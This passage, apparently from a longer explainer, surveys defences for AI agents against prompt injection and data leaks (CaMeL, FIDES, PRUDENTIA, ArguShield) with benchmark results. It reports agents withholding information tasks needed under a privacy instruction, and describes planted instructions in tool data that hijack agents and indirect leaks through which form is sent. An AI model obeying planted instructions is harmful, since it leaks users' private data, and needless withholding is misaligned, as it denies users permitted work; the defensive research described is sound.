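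CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted data. The first writes a short Python program based only on the user's request. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL then runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a rule written in Python examines those records and returns "allow" or "deny". A rule for the letter might look like this, in simplified form:

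```python
def check_send_letter(recipient, salary):
    if recipient in salary.readers:
        return "allow"
    return "deny"
```

CaMeL and FIDES differ mainly in flexibility. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the model look at a result and accept the restrictions that come with doing so. CaMeL could send a letter that the payroll manager asked for, but would struggle with "read my email and do whatever the lender needs".

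### How well do the labels work?

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, pairing each task with every planted instruction from the same setting. The attack counts below exclude cases that AgentDojo misjudged. The other columns show how many tasks the agents completed without an attack. All the agents ran GPT-4o.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
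|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and checks, no variables | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Many of the failures were by design. For example, some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules prevent. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up variable names. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

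The result of zero successful attacks is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, and a company can't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so hiding data in variables wasn't enough by itself.

The test also provides little evidence about keeping a salary from the model. During the evaluation, FIDES hid data in variables only if it was untrusted, regardless of whether it was confidential. A salary from the company's own database would count as trusted, so the model would have read it, although the rules would still have limited where the agent could send it. To keep salaries out of the context, a company would have to turn on hiding for confidential data, which the experiment didn't measure.

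FIDES doesn't stop indirect leaks either. Suppose an agent that has read the salary sends the lender a standard form if the salary is above £30,000 and a longer form if it isn't. Neither form contains the salary, but the lender learns something about it from which form arrives. Costa and colleagues accept this because blocking all such leaks would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

Published accounts of CaMeL agree that it stops most attacks but differ on how much it reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminated nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of performance comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Kolluri and colleagues, who built a successor to FIDES, put the loss for systems of this kind at up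 to 30%.

PRUDENTIA, the successor to FIDES, gives the model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to approve a piece of data once instead of approving every action based on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email instead of answering ten separate prompts. With the o3-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action. With o4-mini, it completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES overall, 73.2% against 75.7%, but needed about half as many approvals.

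The researchers deliberately didn't let users declare a confidential value generally safe to share, because whether that is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Users have to approve each call instead. The payroll manager could approve sending Maureen Tait's salary to her lender without also making it available to the organisation-chart company.

### Checking each argument before it leaves

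Sometimes the model has to read private data and write the call itself. A check can then examine the call before an outside tool receives it, which is also where *ToolMinimize* rewrites arguments. Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, describe a newer system that decides separately about each value in a call. It considers three signals:

- *Value provenance* is where the value came from, such as the user's request, a stored profile or an earlier tool result.
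- *Task relevance* is whether the current task needs the value.
- *Disclosure boundary* is whether this recipient should have the value for this purpose.

Suppose the payroll manager asks the assistant to book Maureen Tait a hotel in York, and the model fills in more of the booking form than it should:

| Value | Where it came from | Does the task need it? | May the hotel have it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
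| Arrival date | The manager's request | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Phone number | A stored profile | It would help | Only if the user agrees | Ask |
| Salary | An earlier tool result | No | No | Hide |

ArguShield applies fixed rules to the signals. "Hide" takes priority and applies to any value that is outside the boundary, has no support in the task or has no reliable source. "Keep" applies only when all three signals are favourable. "Ask" removes the value from the call until the user approves it. The salary would therefore stay out of the booking even if the hotel's form listed it as required.

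Fu and Fu tested this on ArgPrivBench, a set of 120 invented tasks split equally among travel, shopping and healthcare. Half are standard and half are high-risk, with stricter limits on who may receive what. The researchers marked each value "keep", "ask" or "hide", then measured how often the agents released an "ask" or "hide" value without permission. They compared ArguShield with two alternatives, no protection and a privacy instruction in the prompt. The table averages the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.7 Code and Qwen3.7 Plus.

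| Protection | Unauthorized release, standard | Tasks completed, standard | Unauthorized release, high-risk | Tasks completed, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Privacy instruction | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| ArguShield | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

With the privacy instruction, every model released no more information than it did under ArguShield, but agents often withheld information that the task needed. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 48% of high-risk tasks with the instruction, compared with 95% under ArguShield.

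ArguShield's evaluation included no real users, and its completion figures assume that users approve every request. Assuming that they reject every request lowers completion only to about 0.93 on both sets. The release figures are a greater concern because they don't count anything a user approves. ArguShield asked about roughly a fifth of the values, so a tired user who approved them all could disclose data without affecting the score.

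The task relevance signal may also have had an advantage in the benchmark, because it draws partly on the success criteria supplied with each task. A payroll manager's request doesn't come with success criteria, so ArguShield would have to infer more from the request and the tool's schema.

Fu and Fu tested ArguShield on other people's tools, with encouraging results. They took the schemas of 26 public MCP servers, including Shopify's and GitHub's, and wrote a privacy-sensitive scenario for each. They then ran the tools locally and inspected the arguments the tools received. ArguShield reduced the number of tasks that released something they shouldn't have from 24 without protection to one, and all 26 tasks still succeeded. On 123 tasks from an independent benchmark of web agents, it reduced the number with a leak from 98 to 25, while the completion rate fell from 96.7% to 93.5%. Because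 the MCP scenarios were invented, these results don't show how often leaks would occur in ordinary use.

Removing the boundary check increased unauthorized release the most, followed by removing the provenance check. This fits the earlier finding that rules about purpose and destination work better than a list of forbidden fields. Removing the relevance check barely affected releases but led to more questions for the user.

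On standard tasks, ArguShield wrongly released 2.0% of medical, financial and similarly serious values, but 55.2% of low-consequence ones such as preferences and scheduling details. Elsewhere, the paper gives a rate of 5% for preferences and profile details, and doesn't explain the difference. If the higher figure is right, Maureen Tait's request for part-time hours would be among the details most likely to be released, because it looks like a harmless scheduling note.

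The system checks only the arguments of tool calls, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from repeating a salary to a clerk in a shared chat. It doesn't check the agent's memory or its messages to other agents either.
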